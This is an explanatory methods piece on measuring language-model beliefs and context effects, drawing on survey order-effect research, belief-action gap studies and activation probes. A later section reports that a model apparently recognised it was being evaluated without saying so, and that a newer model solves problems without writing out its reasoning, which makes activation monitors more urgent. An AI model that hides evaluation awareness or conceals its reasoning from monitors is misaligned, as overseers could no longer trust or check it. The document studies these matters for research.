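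This is good evidence that conversations with the same model can come to support different beliefs, even when they start from identical text. It is weaker evidence for beliefs shared across the whole model, because all the conversations contained the same patient profile or game transcript. Two unrelated models reading the same text would probably also agree to some extent. To measure what the weights contribute, researchers would need to repeat the comparison between different models.

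The differences between branches also came from text the model had written itself, without any new argument or fact from a user. A long answer can therefore change the context for later answers, so a researcher who asks only one question afterwards cannot tell whether the result is typical of the model or specific to that piece of reasoning.

### When reports and actions disagree

Probabilities predict an agent's decisions less well if the agent doesn't act on what it reports. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model moved through a small grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It could see the whole grid at every step, and the researchers could calculate the best moves.

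In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way but moved into the wall anyway. These cases are striking because the model had the relevant information. They are only illustrations, though, and the researchers obtained the reports separately from the moves, so the model did not have its own report in the context when it moved.

To measure the problem across 3,194 moves, Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether it had opened the door. They also inferred from its past choices how much it valued each position. The belief–action gap is the expected value of the best move under the estimated beliefs minus that of the move the model made.

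For example, suppose a probe gives a 70% chance that the agent is at position A and a 30% chance that it is at B. Moving right is worth 1 from A and 0 from B, so its expected value is 0.70. Moving up is worth 0.2 from A and 0.6 from B, so its expected value is 0.14 + 0.18 = 0.32. If the agent moves up, the gap is 0.38.

The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced gpt-oss-20b to move without reasoning, and 0.268 after it reasoned. The gap shrank even though the probe identified the model's exact position from its activations less often after reasoning. On states that the probe had not seen in training, its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 13.1%.

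The fall in the gap is hard to interpret. The researchers estimated the values of positions separately for before and after reasoning. The "before" estimates predicted only 29.2% of new moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions, while the "after" estimates predicted 45.2%. The gap may therefore have shrunk partly because the later estimates better captured what the model was aiming for. A vaguer estimate of position also tends to make the expected values of different moves more alike, which can reduce the gap without any change in behaviour.

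A more informative experiment interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a direction. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the model later stated its choice in the text, its preference had nearly always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. A model can therefore settle on a decision before its written reasoning appears to reach it.

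The text still influenced the decision. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model partial reasoning copied from another decision and forced it to choose, its choice tended to follow the copied reasoning. Editing the activations during reasoning had much less effect, even where probes could easily read the relevant information.

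## Designing elicitation protocols that control for context

Survey researchers who suspect that one question affects answers to another can ignore the problem, run a split-ballot experiment, ask the questions in random order, or put unrelated "buffer" questions between the two (Schwarz and Hippler, 1992, *Buffer Items*). Schwarz and Hippler thought that most researchers used buffers, although little was known about when they work.

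### How well the survey remedies work

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* points out that randomizing question order spreads the influence of earlier questions evenly but does not remove it. In the Clinton and Gore poll, averaging Clinton's ratings in the two orders (50% and 57%) gives 53.5%. This average makes the comparison with Gore fairer, but it doesn't estimate what people think of Clinton when nobody has mentioned Gore.

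Asking general questions before specific ones works well when the specific questions affect answers to the general ones but not the reverse. In December 2008, 88% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country if they had just rated President George W. Bush's performance, compared with 78% otherwise. Bush's rating hardly depended on the order, so asking about the country first protects the general question with little effect on his rating. Questions about Clinton and Gore affected each other's answers, so neither order protects both.

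Pew Research Center also advises keeping the context similar whenever a survey repeats a question, so that a constant order effect cancels out of the trend. But the effect may not be constant. In December 2004, 57% were dissatisfied when they rated Bush first, and 51% when the general question came first. Over the next four years, dissatisfaction rose by 31 points with the Bush rating first and 27 with the general question first. That difference could easily be chance, and the rise was large with either order.

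Buffers, which are unrelated questions placed between the context and the question of interest, have the least predictable results. George Bishop found that people were more likely to say they seldom followed public affairs if they had first been asked what their representative in Congress had done for the district, which few could answer. The effect hardly changed when Bishop put 33, 40 or 101 unrelated questions between the two, which took 7 to 17 minutes.

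Asking one relevant question reduced the context effect much more. In a survey of 597 people that Schwarz and Hippler describe, 21% said they seldom followed politics when that question came first, and 39.4% said so when it came after the question about their representative. The figure was 29.6% when interviewers also asked how well the representative kept people informed, which gave respondents another possible reason for not knowing the answer. The added question therefore removed about half of the effect. The remaining 8.6-point difference was not statistically significant, but with perhaps 200 people in each group, a sizeable effect could still have remained.

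Buffer questions can even reverse an effect. American students were less supportive of free speech in general right after a question about free speech for a parent-teacher association than right after one about free speech for the Ku Klux Klan. They may have seen the two questions as a pair and taken the general one to be about all other groups. With eight buffer questions in between, students asked about the parent-teacher association were more supportive than those asked about the Klan, probably because they no longer noticed the connection between the questions but still had the group in mind.

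German students answered a similar pair of questions about a right-wing extremist party. Their support for free speech fell below the baseline when six buffer questions separated the pair, and returned to it when there were 31. This result comes from one unpublished student sample, but it fits the idea that people stop noticing the connection between two questions before they forget the first one.

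Knäuper, Schwarz and colleagues (2007) provide more direct evidence about forgetting. Order effects became smaller with age, and among older people they appeared only in those with high working memory. A buffer that works by making people forget will therefore work better on some people than on others.

### What carries over to language models

A language model can still draw on an earlier question after 101 unrelated ones, as long as the earlier question remains in the context. Inserting many unrelated questions is therefore a poor way to prevent carryover, and those questions may have effects of their own. Researchers can prevent it better by starting a new conversation for each question.

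Smith found that order effects often depend on the first answer. In people, this is hard to interpret because those who say yes to a question differ in other ways from those who say no. With a model, the researcher can write either answer into the context, as Kang did, and compare their effects directly. If the model would almost never have given one of those answers, the result may be weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves.

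Copying a conversation lets a researcher ask many questions from the same starting point without any of them affecting the others. With open models, researchers can also examine activations, which can show changes that do not appear in the answers.

### Choosing the proposition and the contexts

Suppose a housing charity that runs a chatbot for tenants wants to know whether the underlying model believes that rent caps lower a city's average rent, and how much earlier conversation changes this. The charity should first make the proposition precise, for example by adding "within five years of their introduction". It should also test the opposite claim, because a model that agrees with both is probably just inclined to agree.

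The charity then needs to decide which contexts it cares about. A single conversation can show that a change is possible, but not how common it is. If the charity samples 40 conversations of the kind tenants have with the chatbot, the results apply to that kind of conversation, but may not apply to landlords or to tenants using a different product.

It is best to settle the analysis before seeing the answers, because with this many conditions there are many ways to find an apparent effect. In their coin experiments, for example, Li and colleagues derived seven predictions from the smaller models and fixed them before running the larger ones.

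### Estimating the shift

The charity mainly wants to know how examples affect the model. Before the question about rent caps, it places six questions about housing, each answered "yes" in favour of regulation, and it compares this context with three others. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Context before the question | Agreement that rent caps lower rents |
|---|---|
| Empty | 30% |
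| Neutral: a passage about a town library, as long as the examples | 38% |
| Irrelevant: six questions about cooking, all answered "yes" | 47% |
| Relevant: six questions about housing, all answered "yes" | 62% |

Agreement is 32 points higher after the housing examples than with an empty context. But the library passage alone raises it by 8 points, and it contains nothing about housing. The effect of the examples' content is therefore

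(62 − 30) − (38 − 30) = 24 points

The empty context cancels out of this calculation, which reduces to 62 − 38. It is still worth measuring because it shows how much the model's answers depend on having any text before them. The library passage serves the same purpose here as in the coin experiments by Li and colleagues.

The irrelevant examples separate the effect of the housing examples' subject from the effect of their form. Six "yes" answers about cooking raise agreement to 47%, so 9 of the 24 points added by the housing examples may come from the model continuing a run of yeses. The other 15 would then come from what the examples say about housing.

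Researchers should also ask each question repeatedly with an empty context to measure how often the answer changes by chance. This matters most when a study selects questions by the model's first answer. If a model says yes to every question with probability 0.7, and the researchers keep only the questions it first answered yes, about 30% of the answers will change to no on a second asking, even with no new context.

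Percentage points understate changes near 0% or 100%, so the charity should also report the change in odds. Moving from 38% to 62% multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7.

The uncertainty of the estimate depends on how many contexts the charity uses and how many answers it collects. Suppose it writes 40 sets of housing examples, each with a neutral passage of the same length, and calculates the shift for each pair. If these shifts have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of their average is 15/√40, or 2.4 points, and the estimate is roughly 24 ± 5. Running one set of examples another thousand times would give a very precise estimate for that set, but wouldn't show whether other sets have the same effect.

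### Wording, labels and saturation

The charity should randomize the order of the examples and of the answer options. If the options have letters, it should also swap the letters, because small models in particular often pick one letter whatever it stands for. It should also use several paraphrases of the question.

The same principle applies to the content of a claim. When Shapira and colleagues had a user and another source support different wrong answers, they ran each pair again with the answers swapped. Otherwise, a model might have appeared to trust the source only because the source's answer was more tempting.

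Paraphrases also provide a baseline for judging whether a difference between contexts is meaningful. Li and colleagues measured how much each model's predictions varied with wording alone and used this "noise floor" to judge whether two conditions were equivalent. If rewording the question about rent caps moves agreement by 10 points, a 4-point difference between two contexts is no reason to think the model treats them differently.

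The position of the question matters too. Li and colleagues put the final prompt either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. They interpreted a readout only if the permitted answers had a combined probability of at least 0.3. If the model puts nearly all its probability on some other word, the ratio of "yes" to "no" describes an answer it would hardly ever give. Kang also cites work showing that first-token probabilities can indicate a different answer from the one the model goes on to write, so sampling some complete answers is worthwhile.

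The charity should also check whether the model gives the same answer nearly every time, which could hide any effect of the examples. If so, it could ask about decisions that require different levels of confidence. A model that always says yes to the plain question may still recommend a policy that requires 70% confidence and reject one that requires 90%.

### Splitting the variance

A variance decomposition shows how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from the proposition, the context, the wording and chance. The invented figures below are the probabilities that a model answers yes to two propositions, each tested in two contexts with two wordings.

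| Proposition | Context | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent caps lower rents | Neutral | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Rent caps lower rents | Housing examples | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Exercise improves sleep | Neutral | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Exercise improves sleep | Housing examples | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The average of all eight is 0.65, so a single yes/no answer has a variance of 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The average is 0.50 for the proposition about rent and 0.80 for the one about exercise. Each is 0.15 from the overall average, so propositions contribute 0.15² = 0.0225 to this variance. The same calculation gives the contributions of context (averages of 0.59 and 0.71) and wording (0.61 and 0.69).

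The housing examples affect only the proposition about rent. Averaged across both propositions, context moves the probability 0.06 above or below 0.65. It moves the probability for rent by 0.12 and doesn't change the one for exercise, so each effect differs from the average by 0.06. The interaction between proposition and context therefore adds 0.06² = 0.0036 to the variance. Sampling adds the average of p(1 − p) over the eight probabilities.

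| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition | 0.0225 | 9.9% |
| Context, same effect on both propositions | 0.0036 | 1.6% |
| Context, different effect on each proposition | 0.0036 | 1.6% |
| Wording | 0.0016 | 0.7% |
| Other combinations | 0.0006 | 0.3% |
| Sampling | 0.1956 | 86.0% |

Most of the variation in single answers is due to chance, even though the examples raise agreement about rent by 24 points. Averaging 100 answers for each combination reduces the sampling variance to about 0.002 and leaves the other rows unchanged. Context then accounts for about 21% of the variance instead of 3%. With an open model, the researcher can often avoid sampling error by reading the probabilities directly, unless the model reasons in writing before it answers.

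If the housing examples had raised agreement about exercise just as much, all of the context variance would be in the first of the two context rows, and a general readiness to say yes would be the more likely explanation of the effect. A real study would need dozens of propositions and contexts, because two of each give very poor estimates of how much others would vary.

### Combining many prompts

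Smolin and Wilder treat each prompt as an imperfect measurement of one hidden degree of belief, z, and estimate how good a measurement it is, whereas averaging over paraphrases treats every prompt as equally informative. For stated probabilities, they assume the answers vary around z according to a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1, with a precision φ. The standard deviation is then √(z(1 − z)/(φ + 1)). If z is 0.6 and φ is 20, this is about 0.11, so answers of 0.5 and 0.7 could easily come from the same belief.

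For decisions with a stated threshold τ, they use

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of τ)

where α measures a general leaning towards yes or no, and β measures how sharply the model's choices change around the threshold. They fitted this equation to two of three ways of stating a threshold (a rule, the costs of mistakes, or a bet) and used it to predict answers to the third. They also fitted it in two domains, such as medicine and the game Werewolf, and predicted decisions in the remaining one. For the most capable models, the predictions remained very accurate in both tests. This makes it less likely that the hidden number only summarises the quirks of particular prompts.

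They did not vary the context, but the same equation could test whether a context changes a belief or only one way of reporting it. The charity would estimate α and β after neutral text and then hold them fixed. Suppose α is 0, β is 2, and the rule is to recommend a rent cap if the probability that it lowers rents is at least one-third. When z is 0.4, the equation predicts that the model will recommend the cap 64% of the time. If the housing examples raise z to 0.6, the predicted rate rises to 90%. If the model's stated probabilities rise from 0.4 to 0.6 but it still recommends the cap 64% of the time, the examples have probably changed its reports more than the belief behind its decisions.

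The reverse pattern is harder to interpret. Examples that favour regulation might make a model give more weight to tenants' interests, lowering the probability at which it recommends a cap. Stating the threshold, or how bad each mistake would be, reduces this problem, but a weaker model may not follow these instructions accurately.

### Source, audience and new evidence

The next step is to find out why the content has an effect. The charity could attribute the same claims about housing to a tenant, a housing economist and a source with a record of mistakes. If the model treats the claims as evidence, its answers should shift most when the source is most reliable. If it is only continuing a pattern, the attribution should make little difference. Having a private grader, rather than the user, read the answers tests whether the model adjusts them to its audience, provided the model has understood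 who will read them.

To test how firmly the model holds its new answer, the charity can make two copies of each conversation. One copy gets evidence against the answer, such as data from ten cities where rent caps did not lower rents, and the other gets a neutral passage of the same length. The difference between the model's answers in the two copies roughly measures how much the evidence moves it, and helps show whether the examples have made it harder to correct.

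### Validating probes

The researcher needs to test a probe in every context where they plan to use it, since its scores can reverse, as they did on "opposite day". The charity should therefore place statements known to be true or false after each context and check that the probe still scores the true ones higher. The statements should appear in the same turn as in the main test, and the researcher should read the activations at the same token.

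Some of these statements should concern the subject of the conversation. A check on general science alone would have missed the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found after long conversations. A stricter test would use well-established claims about housing that a keen supporter of regulation might deny.

If the probe starts to score false claims about housing as true, this test can't show whether the probe has failed or the context has changed what the model represents. A second probe, trained to predict the answer that the conversation calls for, can help distinguish these explanations. If both probes give the same scores in every context, the first probe provides no independent evidence about truth.

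### Tools that translate activations into text

A probe can test only for a property the researcher chose in advance. Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language, so they might reveal something unexpected, such as a model treating the question about rent caps as part of a test.

One of them is the natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds it from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

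The researchers used this method at Anthropic to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and they checked these findings with other methods. Such awareness would matter in a study of context, because a model that recognises a questionnaire may answer it differently than it would answer a tenant asking for help.

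However, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the training does not directly reward true descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activations. If the first copy always wrote "a red bicycle" when the model suspected a test, and the second learned to turn that phrase back into the right activations, the reconstruction would be perfect, but a reader would not learn that the model suspected a test.

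Some evidence suggests that this gap matters in practice. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an earlier tool by Chalnev whose descriptions could be used to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes still classified the same activations more accurately than the tool did. Chalnev took the 95.7% figure mainly as a sign that the reconstruction worked, not that the descriptions were good.

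Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to make descriptions of activations more trustworthy in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. They first reconstruct the text that produced the activations, then have a separate model answer questions about that text. A person can inspect the reconstruction. Across six kinds of text, this approach recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best earlier method, and details up to 9.3 points more often. But recovering the text is of limited use for studying context, because the researcher already knows the text and wants to know how the model interpreted it.

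A tool also needs to indicate when its answer is a guess. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These models had to recover a secret word that the other model had been trained to hide and never output. When the researchers could list the possible words, scoring each one directly gave the best measure of confidence. When the tool had to answer without a list, the best measure was how often 20 sampled answers agreed.

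Methods that inspect activations are nevertheless becoming more important, because a model's written reasoning may reveal less of its thinking than it used to. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published in December, Anthropic's interpretability team reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations.

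Because descriptions of activations may be inaccurate, the charity should treat them as suggestions to test. If a tool reports that the model suspects it is being evaluated, the researcher can rewrite the question to look like an ordinary request and see whether the answer changes. The charity should also give another model only the conversation and ask what the first model might be thinking. If the second model gives the same description, the activations may have added nothing beyond what could be guessed from the text.

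### Interpreting patterns across readouts

The table shows what different combinations of results suggest. "Changed" means the shift after relevant context was clearly larger than the shift after neutral context. The probe column applies only if the probe passed its checks in both contexts.

| Report | Probe | Decisions | Most natural interpretation | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged | The context changed only what the model says | The decisions did not depend on the claim, or the probe missed the change |
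| Changed | Changed | Unchanged | The model represents the new answer but does not act on it | The probe follows the expected answer, or the model failed to apply what it accepts |
| Changed | Unchanged | Changed | The model is acting on a supposition or playing a role consistently | The probe reads the wrong layer or token, or the context changed the model's goals |
| Changed | Changed | Changed | The context changed the model's judgement, at least in this conversation | Thorough role-play, or a new interpretation of the question |
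| Unchanged | Changed | Unchanged | The context changed the format of the activations | A real change too small to affect answers or choices |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed | The context changed what the model values or how cautious it is | Saturation hides a change in the report |
| Unchanged | Changed | Changed | The model is not reporting a change in its judgement | Saturation, or a report that repeats an earlier answer |
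| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | The context had little effect | The context was too weak, or none of the readouts was sensitive enough |

Further tests can narrow down the explanations. When all three readouts change, for example, the researcher can specify that the question is about real cities and challenge the model's answer. If the change persists after both steps, it is less likely that the model is interpreting the question differently or role-playing shallowly. A model that stays in character under every test is still hard to distinguish from one whose beliefs have changed, and someone who holds that beliefs belong to personas may not see a difference.

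### The objection that no context is empty

A question asked with no earlier conversation still has a context. Markers that format the text as a chat come before it, and the developer's hidden instructions may too. A bare question about rent caps, with no greeting or reason for asking, also looks more like an exam or questionnaire item than something a tenant would write. There is therefore no special reason to treat the model's answer as what it really believes.

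Part of the objection does not affect the estimate of the shift, because the empty context cancels out, leaving the neutral context as the comparison. The neutral context is artificial too, because few tenants read a passage about a library before asking about rent. The effect of the examples may also depend on what comes before them. They might raise agreement by 24 points after the library passage but by only 10 in the middle of a long conversation about a landlord, which already contains many facts about housing.

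The charity can deal with this by adding the housing examples to a sample of real conversations and adding neutral text of the same length to copies of those conversations. The average difference between the two versions estimates the effect in ordinary use, and the spread of the differences shows how much the effect depends on the conversation. This takes more work than using an empty context, and real conversations contain details that make the results harder to explain. A short, artificial context is therefore better for finding out how an effect works, although real conversations give a better estimate of its size in practice.

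An empty context is also useful for comparing models, or versions of the same model, because it is easy to reproduce. Survey researchers keep question order constant so that they can compare results, but other changes can still disrupt the comparison. When Pew Research Center moved from telephone interviews to an online panel, the move disrupted some trends more than others, especially those on sensitive topics such as personal finances and religious attendance. Similarly, a change in a chatbot's hidden instructions could affect its answers about rent caps but not those about capital cities, even if the visible text of the test stayed the same.
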